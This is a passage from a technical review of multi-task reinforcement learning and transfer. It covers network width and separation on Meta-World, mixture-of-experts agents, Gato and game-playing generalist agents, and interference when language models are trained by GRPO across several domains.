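| MOORE | Several expert networks describe the state in different ways, and each task combines their outputs | 83.2% | 72.0% |

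McLean and colleagues then took a plain network with three hidden layers, a task identifier and a separate action output for each task. They widened its layers to match the size of each special architecture without exceeding its number of weights. They trained every agent with SAC on 2 million steps of experience per task and ran each experiment ten times. At matched size, the plain network performed at least as well as the special architectures.

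Widening the network further helped, with diminishing returns, but adding a fourth layer did not. The widest networks had 4,096 units per layer, giving about 34 million weights between the hidden layers, compared with about 320,000 for layers of 400 units.

They also varied the actor and the critic separately on MT10, starting with 1,024 units per layer in each. Shrinking the actor to 400 or even 200 units made little difference, but shrinking the critic to either size greatly reduced success. The 200-unit actor has only about 80,000 weights between its hidden layers, compared with 25 times as many in the 1,024-unit actor, so a small network can represent a policy for all ten tasks.

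A critic may need more capacity because it has to predict returns for many tasks with different rewards. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025) similarly describes high-capacity value functions as "efficient multi-task learners" in its subtitle. But larger critics also help agents that learn a single task, according to earlier work that McLean and colleagues cite, so part of the benefit may be unrelated to competition between tasks.

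Like the small DQN networks, the small critic might have been large enough to represent the right predictions but unable to learn them. Distilling the large critic into a small one would test this. If the small one could reproduce the predictions, the original small critic was limited by its training rather than its capacity. Training single-task agents with equally wide networks would also show whether extra width reduces negative transfer or simply raises every score.

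### When a network stops learning

Pu and colleagues report a failure that looks more like lost plasticity. They trained UniZero, an agent that learns to predict its environment and plans by searching through possible futures, on eight Atari games at once. It soon mastered Pong, but its performance in Seaquest and Chopper Command improved for a while and then collapsed.

As the scores fell, many more neurons became dormant, meaning their output stayed close to zero. A dormant neuron receives almost no gradient, so its weights hardly change and it may never recover. The network's internal features also became less varied.

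Lack of capacity alone doesn't easily explain the collapse, because the same network had already played Seaquest better. It could explain the collapse only if other games improved at Seaquest's expense. The collapse may have caused the dormant neurons rather than the other way around, or unstable training may have caused both.

McLean and colleagues found that large networks have fewer dormant neurons when they train on more tasks. On MT10, wider networks had more dormant neurons, and the 4,096-unit network had the most. On MT50, networks of the same widths had almost none. Tests with 25 tasks also fitted this pattern.

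McLean and colleagues conclude that varied tasks protect a large network from losing plasticity. A simpler explanation for the dormant neurons is that a very wide network doesn't need all its neurons for ten tasks. Success rates on MT10 still rose as the networks widened, so the dormant neurons did no visible harm there. A direct test of plasticity would give each trained network a new task and compare its learning speed with a fresh network's.

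### Separate parts for separate tasks

If plain networks do as well as special architectures of the same size, it may seem that separating tasks has no value. The results of Joshi and colleagues are more favourable to separation, at least with many tasks. These are the 95% intervals for the success rate:

| Network | MT10 | MT50 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 87.0–88.0% | 60.9–65.4% |
| Plain, separate output per task | 81.4–88.2% | 71.5–76.6% |
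| PaCo | 81.6–86.6% | 67.0–73.3% |
| MOORE, one output | 81.6–87.6% | 64.6–68.3% |
| MOORE, separate output per task | 83.9–89.0% | 77.4–82.2% |

With ten tasks, no architecture clearly beat the plain network. With 50, the best version of MOORE averaged 79.5%, about 16 points more than the plain network. Most of this gain came from separate outputs, which by themselves added about 11 points to the plain network's score. (Separate value outputs alone had not helped IMPALA, as the control experiment for PopArt showed.)

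Network size may explain some of the rest. The plain network had layers of 256, 128 and 64 units, or roughly 64,000 weights. MOORE used six experts on MT50, each several times larger than the plain network. Joshi and colleagues did not test a plain network as large as MOORE, so their result doesn't contradict that of McLean and colleagues.

Separation did much worse on the four-legged robot's obstacle courses. On the easy version, the plain network completed 80.4% of the course on average, compared with 73.2% for separate outputs and 64.6% for MOORE. PaCo beat the plain network on the hard version, by 58.7% to 54.5%, but not when training moved gradually from easy to hard courses. Joshi and colleagues suggest that the courses are too similar for the architectures to help. When one way of walking works on many courses, each separate output has to learn it again from less experience.

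### ScaleZero's mixture of experts

Pu and colleagues make the strongest case for separation. They tested several changes to UniZero on eight Atari games, and a mixture of experts gave the biggest improvement. A method for correcting conflicting gradients gave inconsistent results and made each training step about 40% slower.

In a mixture of experts, a layer of the network contains several smaller networks, called experts (not the same as single-task experts), and a router chooses which of them to use for each input. Each such layer in the ScaleZero agent has eight experts, of which the router picks one, plus a shared expert that processes every input. Different games can therefore update different weights.

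They then trained one ScaleZero agent on 26 Atari games, with far less experience per game than the IMPALA agents had. The scores are human-normalised:

| Agent | Weights | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 single-task UniZero agents | 44 million each | 38% | 21% |
| One UniZero agent for all games | 160 million | 31% | 16% |
| One ScaleZero agent for all games | 366 million | 39% | 16% |

ScaleZero's mean is slightly above that of the single-task agents, but its median is lower than theirs and no better than plain UniZero's. The improvement therefore came from some of the games, and ScaleZero still did poorly on others, such as Private Eye. On 18 simulated control tasks, it beat the single-task agents on 5, tied on 2 and did worse on 11, mostly by small margins.

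ScaleZero also differs from plain UniZero in size, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of separation. ScaleZero's main block of layers has 4.5 times as many weights, although it uses only about a fifth of them for any one input, so the computation per input is similar. Its image-processing layers also differ. A comparison with a plain network widened to the same number of weights, like the one McLean and colleagues used, would help show how much the separation contributed.

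Pu and colleagues also argue mathematically that a mixture of experts limits gradient conflict. They measure the conflict between two tasks as minus the cosine of the angle between their gradients. If the conflict on any single expert is at most G, the conflict across all of them is at most

G × cos(u, v)

For each expert, the list u contains the share of task 1's inputs that the router sends there, multiplied by the length of task 1's gradient. The list v contains the same for task 2. Suppose there are two experts and all the gradients have equal length. If the router sends 80% of task 1's inputs to expert 1 and 20% to expert 2, and does the reverse for task 2, the limit is 0.47G. If the tasks use entirely different experts, the limit is zero.

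How much this helps depends on the router. Early in training, its choices are close to random. For K tasks that each pick one of M experts, Pu and colleagues limit the expected conflict to G times the chance that at least two tasks pick the same one:

1 − M! / ((M − K)! Mᴷ)

With eight tasks and eight experts, the chance that at least two tasks share an expert is 99.8%. With 26 tasks, some must share, so the chance is 100% and the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction. This limit is pessimistic for any particular pair of tasks, which would be assigned the same expert only one time in eight.

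Later the router settles on a set of experts for each task. If two tasks' sets have sizes a and b and share U experts, the limit becomes approximately G × U/(ab). For two tasks with two experts each and one in common, that is about G/4. The derivation assumes simple linear experts and tasks whose observations form separate clusters. It also leaves out the shared expert, which every task updates. A lower limit doesn't guarantee less conflict, since the conflict in a plain network may be well below that network's own limit.

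Measurements on eight games support part of the argument. The worst conflict between any two games was lower in the mixture-of-experts layers than in the corresponding plain layers, and the router gradually concentrated each game on fewer experts. Nearly all the remaining conflict was in the shared expert. But Pu and colleagues count a task's gradient as zero on any expert it didn't use, so measured conflict falls automatically when tasks use different experts. At the output of the image-processing layers, conflict was about the same as in the plain network.

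Another version of ScaleZero adds weights during training. At each stage, it freezes the existing weights, adds a small trainable set and stops practising tasks it has already solved. On the 18 control tasks, it reached the target performance with 71.5% of the usual amount of experience. Some of that reduction may come from dropping the solved tasks, which a network of fixed size could also do.

### More sharing or more separation

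Extra weights can reduce interference in two opposite ways. They can give each task its own neurons, so that the tasks' gradients change different weights and hardly affect one another. Or they can let the network learn a shared mechanism that a smaller one couldn't, such as a general way of moving a robot's hand to a given position, so that practice on one task helps with others.

Both would raise scores, so either could explain the improvement that McLean and colleagues found in wider networks, as well as the improvement with size in Gato, an agent that learned hundreds of tasks by imitation. ScaleZero, like Distral, has the separation built in, so its success is little evidence of how a plain network would organise itself.

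In the lever example, a perfect score can't show whether a network learned a shared rule or stored each task's answer separately. One network could use the shared rule a = wz, while another stored −1 for task A and +1 for task B in separate weights, and both would earn the maximum reward in both tasks. They would differ only in a new task, such as one where z is 0.5 and the right position is also 0.5. The shared rule would move the lever to 0.5 at once, but nothing in the other network's two stored positions would lead it there.

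## Transfer between domains: Gato and later generalist agents

The test in the lever example, which gives the network a task it has never seen, also works on a larger scale. If practice at playing Atari games and captioning photos helped a network learn to control a robot arm, the network would have learned something fairly general, but something narrower if only practice with other robot arms helped.

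Researchers have run this test on Gato, a 2022 agent trained in many unrelated domains at once, and on later agents that play many video games.

### How Gato works

In *A Generalist Agent*, Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) trained Gato, a single transformer with 1.18 billion weights, on 604 tasks. These included Atari games, Meta-World, block stacking with a robot arm, and DeepMind Lab, the 3D world that DMLab-30 also uses. Control tasks supplied about 85% of the training data. The rest was text, and images with captions or questions.

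To fit all this into one network, Reed and colleagues turned everything into a sequence of tokens, the units that a transformer reads and writes. Text becomes pieces of words, an image becomes a row of small squares, and a button press becomes a whole number. A continuous quantity, such as the force on a joint, is rounded to one of 1,024 levels. Gato learns to predict the next token from the ones before it. Training minimises

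−Σ mₗ log p(sₗ | s₁, …, sₗ₋₁)

where sₗ is the token at position l. The factor mₗ is 1 if that token is text or an action and 0 otherwise, so Gato learns to write and to act but not to predict what it will see.

Most of the recorded behaviour came from expert agents while they were learning their tasks by reinforcement. Reed and colleagues kept only the episodes with a return of at least 80% of the expert's best sustained return on that task. Gato then learned to imitate the recorded actions and was never trained to maximise reward itself.

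Gato's results therefore help show whether very different tasks can share weights, but they do not directly show what training by reward would produce. Imitation removes two of the four candidate causes of negative transfer: unequal returns and interference through the agent's own experience. Conflicting gradients and a lack of capacity could still cause it.

Gato receives no task identifier. In training, a quarter of the sequences began with an excerpt from another episode of the same task, and half of those excerpts came from the end of the episode and often showed the goal. In tests, Gato starts with part of a successful demonstration. It can take in only 1,024 tokens at a time, which may cover just a few steps when the observations are images.

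Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 of the 604 tasks, on a scale where 0% is random play and 100% is expert performance. Its average score varied greatly between domains.

| Domain | Gato's score |
|---|---|
| BabyAI (following instructions in a grid world) | 93.2% |
| DeepMind Lab | 91.4% |
| Meta-World | 87.0% |
| DeepMind Control Suite (simulated bodies and machines), from numerical readings | 63.6% |
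| Simulated block stacking | 58.0% |
| Atari | 30.9% |
| DeepMind Control Suite, from images | 26.3% |

A low score here isn't necessarily a sign of negative transfer. Gato learned by imitating experts that had learned from reward, and an imitator trained on one task alone might also fall short of its teacher. The hardest BabyAI level allows a rough comparison with single-task imitators. Two networks trained only on that level, with a million demonstrations, succeeded 77% and 90% of the time. Gato succeeded 75% of the time, which looks respectable given that it had only 100,000 demonstrations of the level.

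### Four held-out tasks

To find out what Gato's varied training was good for, Reed and colleagues removed four tasks from the data, one from each of four domains. They then pretrained several versions of a smaller network, with 364 million weights:

- One learned from all the remaining data.
- One learned only from other tasks in the same domain as the held-out task.
- One learned only from images and text, with no control data.
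- One had no pretraining at all.

Reed and colleagues then fine-tuned each version on one to 1,000 demonstrations of the held-out task, repeating this with three different selections of demonstrations. They would have preferred to show the network a demonstration and let it adapt without further training, but a useful demonstration doesn't fit into 1,024 tokens.

| Held-out task | Best pretraining | Pretraining on images and text only |
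|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, swinging a pole upright (Control Suite) | All data, followed by same domain | No benefit |
| Assembly with a robot arm (Meta-World) | All data, by a smaller margin | Worse than no pretraining |
| Collecting apples in the right order (DeepMind Lab) | Same domain, with no visible gain from adding the rest | Some benefit |
| Boxing (Atari) | None | No benefit |

Reed and colleagues explain the pattern by what the network observes. In cartpole and assembly, it receives numbers, such as positions and angles, so pretraining on photographs helps little. In DeepMind Lab, it receives fairly natural-looking images, and learning to caption photographs may help it recognise what is in them. In Boxing, which looks unlike anything else in the data, the network trained from scratch seemed to do better than every pretrained version, including the one trained on other Atari games.

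The most informative comparison is between pretraining on all data and on same-domain data, because it shows what the distant domains add. Data from those domains helped on cartpole, helped a little on assembly and didn't help on boxing. It made no visible difference on the apple task, where same-domain pretraining already came close to the maximum reward of 19 and left almost no room for improvement.

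Even the gain on cartpole may have come from similar tasks. Gato's other data included 38 simulated walking and hopping bodies, which, like cartpole, move according to simulated physics and have their state recorded as numbers. They are much more similar to cartpole than Atari or web text is. Reed and colleagues would have had to remove one domain at a time to find the source of the gain.

The experiment also covers only four tasks, one per domain, so a peculiarity of Boxing would look like a general property of Atari games. Reed and colleagues trained only one network for each kind of pretraining, because more would have cost too much. They also report the best level reached during fine-tuning, which tends to overstate performance when results fluctuate. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the benefit of varied pretraining depends heavily on the task, but weak evidence about which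 domains help which.

### Atari alone and Atari with everything else

Reed and colleagues also trained a network of Gato's full size solely on Atari, using 51 games. This network beat the average human on 44 of them, while Gato did so on 23. It fell short only on the seven games where the experts that produced the training recordings also scored below the human average.

The Atari-only network could imitate good play in all 51 games with one set of weights, which fits the earlier success of distilling several games into one student. Performance was worse when a network also had to learn hundreds of tasks from other domains. Because both networks learned many Atari games at once, the comparison doesn't show that the games interfere with one another.

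Unequal returns, which explain part of IMPALA's shortfall on Atari, can't explain Gato's. There are at least three other possible explanations.

The first is capacity. Reed and colleagues kept Gato small enough to control a real robot without delay, and they suggest that a larger version would do better.

Gato may also have trained too little on Atari. It trained on about 524 billion tokens (a million updates, each with 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens), about 50 billion of them from these 51 games. If the Atari-only network trained for as long, it processed about ten times as many Atari tokens. But Gato had already gone through its recordings of these games roughly 40 times on average, so it's unclear how much another few hundred passes would have helped.

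The remaining possibility is conflicting gradients, which Reed and colleagues did not measure. Researchers could train both networks on the same number of Atari tokens and then widen the general one. If the gap remained with equal Atari data but closed after the widening, limited capacity would be the likely cause.

For Meta-World, the Gato team trained a small specialist, with 79 million weights, to imitate 50 single-task experts. It succeeded 96.6% of the time across the 50 tasks, compared with 79.5% for Joshi and colleagues' best reward-trained network. The two groups used different versions of the tasks, but the gap fits the earlier evidence from distillation.

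### Larger networks and a new stacking task

Gato's results on network size point towards more general learning. Reed and colleagues compared networks with 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion weights after the same amount of training, and average performance rose with each increase in size. Larger networks also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes. As with the wider networks on Meta-World, these results alone don't show that size reduced interference.

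The other result comes from a real robot arm. In all of Gato's robot data, the arm stacks a red block on a blue one. Reed and colleagues spent under three hours recording 500 demonstrations of a new task, stacking blue on green. They fine-tuned Gato on these demonstrations, plus some simulated ones that improved the result. Gato then succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained from scratch on the new task succeeded in 0.5%. Without pretraining, the network usually moved towards the blue block and sometimes picked it up, but almost never produced a stable stack.

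The large difference doesn't show that training on Atari or text helped, because Gato's pretraining included about 15,000 real and 387,000 simulated recordings of successful stacking. Gato could already grip and place blocks and mainly had to learn which block went where, while the comparison network had to learn everything from the new demonstrations.

A further experiment, in simulation with the 364-million-parameter network, tested how much data from other domains helped with stacking. The network pretrained only on stacking data did best overall. It matched a strong baseline after a single demonstration and outperformed it with more. A network pretrained only on the Control Suite also beat the one pretrained on all the data, both before any fine-tuning and after a lot of it. For stacking, most of the useful experience came from closely related data, and the more distant data seem to have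 hurt performance at this size.

### Agents for many games

Researchers have since concentrated on video games, which offer many different worlds with similar controls. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li et al., 2026) reviews this work and distinguishes two achievements that are both called generality. The learning method DreamerV3 handled more than 150 tasks with one set of hyperparameters, but it trained a separate network for each task. An agent such as Gato uses the same weights for every task, and only that kind of agent can show transfer between tasks.

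Multi-Game Decision Transformers, also from 2022, trained one network on recordings from 41 Atari games. The network receives a desired return as part of its input and chooses actions that accompanied such returns in the recordings. It was then tested on five new games and needed fine-tuning for each. Atari policies can fail even after much smaller changes. Luo and colleagues cite 2018 experiments in which a policy broke down when researchers switched the game to a different mode.

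Results are better in 3D worlds. In *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds*, Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues (2024) trained an agent called SIMA to follow written instructions such as "go to the spaceship". SIMA sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and learned by imitating human players. Most of its tasks take less than about ten seconds. They tested it in seven environments, including commercial games in which the player explores space, builds factories or controls a destructive goat.

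SIMA did 67% better on average than specialists that each learned to act in only one environment. This figure is relative, so if a specialist completed 30% of its tasks, a gain of that size would bring SIMA to 50%. SIMA's advantage was statistically significant in all seven environments, which is clear evidence of positive transfer. The specialists used the same pretrained vision components as SIMA, so these components can't explain the advantage.

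Overfitting might explain some of the gap. All the agents trained for 1.2 million steps, so a specialist went through its smaller set of recordings many more times. For the goat game, which had little data, Abi Raad and colleagues looked for the best stopping point and chose 400,000 steps. They didn't do this for the other six environments. Stopping those specialists earlier might have narrowed the gap, as early stopping did in Kurin and colleagues' face-photograph experiment.

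Abi Raad and colleagues also trained agents with one environment held out, then tested them in it without fine-tuning. In the goat game, such an agent did about as well as the specialist. Its vision components had not been trained on that game either, so this is the cleanest of their transfer tests.

Although their averages were equal, the two agents were good at different things. The agent new to the game had transferred skills that many games require, such as walking down a hill or picking up an object of a given colour, and it used the convention that the left mouse button grabs things. It lacked skills specific to the game, and the specialist was better at those.

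SIMA's results resemble IMPALA's on DMLab-30 more than Gato's on Atari. SIMA's worlds differ in appearance and rules, but moving, turning and looking work much the same way in each, and practice in one world helps in the others.

### SIMA 2

In *SIMA 2* (2025), the successor to SIMA, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team trained a version of Gemini, Google's family of language models, on recorded gameplay. They mixed in some data of the kind Gemini was originally trained on, which kept the model from losing its earlier abilities. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with automatic checks, using only the training environments.

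SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as the first SIMA in those environments and came close to human players. It did best at interacting with things and handling objects, and was further behind in combat and gathering resources. The SIMA Team also report that it performed well in games it had never practised, such as a Viking survival game.

Comparing SIMA 2 with the first SIMA gives poor evidence about transfer between games, because SIMA 2 has a different base model, different data and an added stage of reinforcement learning. Any of these could have raised its score without training on one game improving performance on another.

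Some of SIMA 2's abilities clearly come from language training. It learned to act from English instructions only, but it also follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin. When told to go to the house "colored like a ripe tomato", it heads for the red one. Gemini had already learned what these words mean, and training on games connected those meanings with movement, so two separately learned abilities can combine to solve a task that neither covers alone.

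### How far the gains reach

An experiment that varies the distance between training and test worlds tests transfer better than a comparison of finished agents does. Luo and colleagues describe one such experiment, *Scaling in Games* (2026), by Kuan Zhang and colleagues. It used continued pretraining, in which a model already trained on broad data trains further on recorded gameplay, and covered 120 combinations of model size, amount of data and number of different worlds.

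More data improved performance in the worlds it came from. A greater variety of worlds improved transfer to related worlds but brought only limited gains in distant ones. Early in training, performance rose across all kinds of worlds as the model learned to use the interface. Later gains were limited to the training worlds and related ones.

This pattern helps in interpreting the success of game agents, whose most widely transferable skill seems to be turning what is on the screen into key presses and mouse movements. Their knowledge of particular worlds transfers only to similar ones. An agent's learning could transfer this way even if the agent had no general mechanism for choosing actions to reach goals.

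Gamer, an agent that builds on this study, combined continued pretraining with instruction-following and reinforcement learning in one role-playing game. The agent was tested on two side quests that it had not practised. Between the end of pretraining and the end of reinforcement learning, its success rate at intermediate goals rose from 34.4% to 80.0% on one quest and from 47.9% to 83.6% on the other. As Luo and colleagues point out, these were new tasks in a familiar game, so the result doesn't show whether the agent's skills would transfer to unfamiliar games.

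A distillation experiment, also in their survey, did test new games, and transfer helped more consistently on the first tasks than on harder ones. The student, a model with 4 billion weights, learned from rule-based teachers in two or three browser games and then played another. On the first task in each of two target games, it succeeded in 26 and 24 of 30 attempts, while the best alternatives succeeded in 19 and 12. On harder tasks in the same games, which were impossible to finish in the time allowed, the student got further than the alternatives in one game (39.4% progress against 24.3%) and about as far in the other (58.0% against 59.6%).

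The gain can also be modest. *NitroGen* (2026) describes an agent trained on recordings of more than 1,000 games. To measure transfer, its designers left one game out, fine-tuned the agent on limited data from that game, and compared it with an identical network trained from scratch with the same data and compute. Across different amounts of data, the pretrained agent completed 10% more tasks on average. This is also a relative figure, equivalent to a rise from 40% to 44%. The benefit varied by type of game and task.

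Variety in pretraining may help mainly by making later learning faster. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) tested networks that predict what a game will do next, rather than choose actions. After pretraining on between 2 and 20 games, each network trained briefly on 1,000 moves from each of five new games. The share of frames it predicted perfectly rose from 26.8% with 2 pretraining games to 35.3% with 20. Variety mattered more than quantity, since 20 games gave 34.0% and 4 games gave 29.2% with about the same amount of data. Before this brief training, however, no network predicted more than 3% of frames perfectly.

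These networks therefore showed a clear benefit from transfer after fine-tuning, but a test without fine-tuning would have detected almost none. The exact figures may be optimistic because they come from a single pretraining run and the researchers developed their method of brief training while looking at the same five games.

*Player-1* (2026) trained a model with 9 billion weights on recorded play, then by reinforcement learning in 16 artificial environments made for the project and grouped by the kinds of control they require. Luo and colleagues report that the model succeeded on 38.3% of a set of Minecraft tasks, compared with 12.6% for the best competing model. Because the comparison is with other models, it doesn't show how much the artificial environments contributed.

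In *Game2Player* (2026), training on 307 hours of play in adapted web games raised a 9-billion-parameter model's progress on a separate benchmark from 30.0% to 53.1%. Human beginners reached 82.6%. The gain is large, but learning to press the right key at the right moment would improve a model's results in most games of this kind, even if it learned nothing more general about reaching goals.

### Shared controls and language

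Transfer seems to depend partly on whether the new task has familiar controls. Luo and colleagues give the example of gathering a resource. The goal is the same in many games, but an agent still has to recognise the resource on the screen and use the right controls to gather it. An agent trained to press a few buttons can't immediately aim a camera with a mouse. This may be why researchers find more transfer among 3D games that share a keyboard-and-mouse interface than Reed and colleagues found between Gato's domains, where an action could be a button press in one task and a set of joint forces in another.

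It's harder to say how much language and image pretraining adds. NitroGen receives no language instructions, so transfer between games can occur without them, although its average gain was small. When Abi Raad and colleagues replaced SIMA's pretrained vision components with ones trained from scratch, performance fell substantially overall, but the drop was statistically significant in only four of the seven environments. The pretrained components had learned from videos and captioned images, while SIMA's language component had no pretraining, so the experiment provides evidence about visual knowledge rather than reasoning in words.

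In Gato, pretraining on images and text helped on one of four held-out tasks. But Gato was far smaller than current language models, and text made up less than 7% of its training data. SIMA 2 makes much better use of language, but its results don't show how much this explains its success in new games. None of these projects trained matching agents with and without language pretraining, on the same games with the same controls, and then tested both on games that differed from the training games to varying degrees.

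The strongest language models now do well in games designed to be unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive games in which a player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that included OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context.

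These scores show that a model can handle unfamiliar rules, well beyond what the agents trained mainly on gameplay have demonstrated. Because both results used the same weights, they also show how much performance depends on the software around the model. They don't show which part of training let the model handle new rules, or whether training on one kind of task helped with another.

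## Reinforcement learning of language models on several domains

Researchers have used reinforcement learning to train smaller language models on mathematics, code, conversation and other domains, both separately and together, to test whether training on one domain helps with another. Some found that the domains hardly interfere, while others found clear losses in performance.

### Starting from a pretrained model

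The networks trained on Atari or Meta-World began with random weights. A language model begins reinforcement learning after pretraining on a huge amount of text, so it can already solve some mathematics problems, write some code and hold a conversation. Reinforcement learning changes these abilities, so training on mathematics alone can leave the model worse at code than before.

A model trained on several domains can be compared with two baselines. One is the base model before reward training, and the other is the single-task expert, a copy of the base model trained on one domain. Only the comparison with the expert measures negative transfer, because a model trained on four domains can beat the base model at code and still do worse than the code expert.

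Researchers either mix questions from all the domains in each batch (mixed training) or train on one domain after another (sequential training). Most use GRPO or a close variant. In a group of G answers to the same question, answer k, with reward rₖ, gets the advantage

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The advantages in a group always add up to zero.

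### Four domains that mostly coexist

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* that reinforcement learning on different domains causes little interference. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model that had learned to reason by imitating the larger DeepSeek-R1. Their four domains were mathematics, science, code, and logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. They compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model imitates written solutions. For these tests they used LoRA, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a much smaller set of added ones.

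They first trained on one domain at a time and tested on all four. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 82.0 | 34.9 | 31.0 | 15.0 |
| SFT on mathematics | 84.4 | 28.0 | 15.0 | 12.4 |
| SFT on science | 74.6 | 43.5 | 10.0 | 10.5 |
| SFT on logic | 78.4 | 36.0 | 35.0 | 14.1 |
| SFT on code | 79.6 | 38.4 | 31.0 | 15.8 |
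| GRPO on mathematics | 85.6 | 42.5 | 33.0 | 15.6 |
| GRPO on science | 83.2 | 48.5 | 31.0 | 15.9 |
| GRPO on logic | 83.8 | 41.0 | 38.0 | 16.1 |
| GRPO on code | 81.6 | 38.7 | 34.0 | 17.8 |

SFT raised accuracy on the trained domain by 4.0 points on average and lowered it on the other domains by 5.1. GRPO raised accuracy by 6.8 points on the trained domain and by 2.3 on the others.

Most of GRPO's benefit to untrained domains was in science, where the base model scored 34.9%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing on four-choice questions. Training on mathematics, logic or code may have taught the model something basic, such as finishing its reasoning and stating an answer. The other nine changes in untrained domains average only 1.1 points, less than the uncertainty on most of the scores.

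Zhu and colleagues then trained on all four domains, either mixed or in the order mathematics, science, code, logic:

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed SFT | 84.6 | 38.9 | 34.0 | 16.0 |
| Sequential SFT | 78.2 | 31.1 | 9.0 | 14.3 |
| Mixed GRPO | 85.2 | 43.2 | 37.0 | 15.7 |
| Sequential GRPO | 86.6 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 17.3 |

(Here they give the base model's mathematics score as 83.1% instead of 82.0%, which makes no difference to the pattern.)

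Sequential GRPO beat the base model in all four domains and matched or beat the experts in three. Sequential SFT did worse than the base model in every domain. But mixed SFT improved all four, so imitating solutions from several domains at once didn't prevent the model from learning them. The harm from sequential SFT was forgetting, which appeared when the model stopped practising a domain.

Mixed GRPO, however, did worse than the GRPO experts in all four domains, by 5.3 points in science and by 0.4 to 2.1 points in the others. So even this experiment shows some negative transfer relative to the experts.

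### Small updates in unrelated directions

To explain the difference between SFT and GRPO, Zhu and colleagues subtracted the base model's weights from each trained model's weights and compared the resulting updates:

| | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of an update | 7.4 | 0.03 |
| Weights that changed by more than 0.00001 | 93% | about 20% |
| Size of the cosine between two domains' updates | about 0.1 to 1 | about 0.00001 |

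They conclude that the GRPO updates are almost perpendicular, which lets them coexist in one network.

Almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space this large. The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero and has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For 1.5 billion weights, that is

1 / √1,500,000,000 ≈ 0.000026

The reported cosine between the updates is no larger than expected for two random ones. Even so, training on mathematics raised the science score by 7.6 points. A cosine near zero evidently doesn't rule out transfer, so it can't rule out interference either.

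One reason is that each update is the total change over many steps of a separate run. To first order, the effect of mathematics training on science depends on the inner product of the mathematics update with the gradient for science, which the cosine between two finished updates doesn't measure. The cosine also sums over the whole network, so agreement in some parts can cancel disagreement in others.

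The cosines don't explain the damage from SFT either. Zhu and colleagues count any large overlap as interference, even though a positive cosine would normally suggest that two tasks help each other. Only some pairs of SFT updates, such as mathematics and code, pointed in opposite directions.

The difference in length is a more promising explanation. If a later update Δ moves the weights away from θ, the score J on an earlier task becomes approximately

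J(θ + Δ) ≈ J(θ) + g · Δ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

where g is the gradient for the earlier task and H describes the curvature. Once the model has learned that task well, g is close to zero and most of the damage comes from the last term, which grows with the square of the update's length. The SFT updates were about 250 times as long as the GRPO updates. If the curvature along them were the same, they would do about 60,000 times as much damage, whatever the angle between the tasks' updates.

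*One Step, One Lead* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a theory by Lei Yang, Siyu Ding and Deyi Xiong that attributes damage in one domain to the curvature along a later domain's update. The curvature won't be equal for GRPO and SFT, since GRPO achieved larger gains with much shorter updates. Some of the difference in update length may also be due to SFT's learning rate, which was more than three times as high, and its mostly different data.

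### The argument from zero-sum advantages

Zhu and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect little interference. Let Sₖ be ∇ log π for answer k, the direction in weight space that makes this answer more likely. Split it into the group's average S̄ and a remainder δSₖ. Because the advantages add up to zero, the average cancels out of the GRPO gradient:

(1/G) Σ Aₖ Sₖ = (1/G) Σ Aₖ δSₖ

Take a network with three weights and a question with four answers, of which the first two are correct:

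| Answer | Sₖ | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1, 0) | +1 |
| 2 | (10, 3, 0) | +1 |
| 3 | (10, −1, 0) | −1 |
| 4 | (10, −3, 0) | −1 |

The GRPO gradient is (0, 2, 0), because the four tens cancel. If the answers in another domain share the same ten but differ in the third weight instead of the second, their gradient is (0, 0, 2), and its inner product with the first is zero. SFT on one answer from each domain would have gradients (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.99.

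Zhu and colleagues use this to bound the size of the inner product between two domains' gradients. For SFT, the bound is the product of the typical lengths of S in the two domains, and for GRPO it is the product of the typical lengths of δS. They measured typical lengths of about 7.1 for S and 0.01 for δS, so the bounds are roughly 50 for SFT and 0.0001 for GRPO.

Zero-sum advantages don't prevent conflict, because these limits apply only to the size of the inner product, not to its sign or the angle between the gradients. Two short gradients can still point in opposite directions. In the earlier example with red and green lights, GRPO would change the lengths of the two gradients but not their directions, so the cosine would still be −½.

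A second derivation does limit the angle, but it assumes that the remainders from different domains overlap very little, which is close to its conclusion. It also assumes that all the answers share a large common direction, which is doubtful for a model that trains on its own answers. The probability-weighted average of ∇ log π over every answer the model could give is exactly zero, so if the model samples in proportion to those probabilities, there is little common direction to cancel.

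Zhu and colleagues also compared S itself between domains, which comes closer to comparing gradients at a single step. The cosine was about 0.1 for SFT and 0.001 for GRPO. The GRPO cosine is small, but about 40 times what would typically occur by chance with 1.5 billion weights.

### Adding up separate updates

If the updates hardly interact, one could train on each domain separately and then simply add the updates to the base model. Zhu and colleagues call this Parallel-RL and tested it on six benchmarks, training all the weights instead of using LoRA. They also included a 7-billion-parameter model. The table gives the average gain over the base model in percentage points:

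| Method | 1.5 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO experts, each on its own domain | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| Mixed GRPO | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Sequential GRPO | 10.2 | 7.5 |
| Sum of separate GRPO updates | 6.6 | 3.3 |
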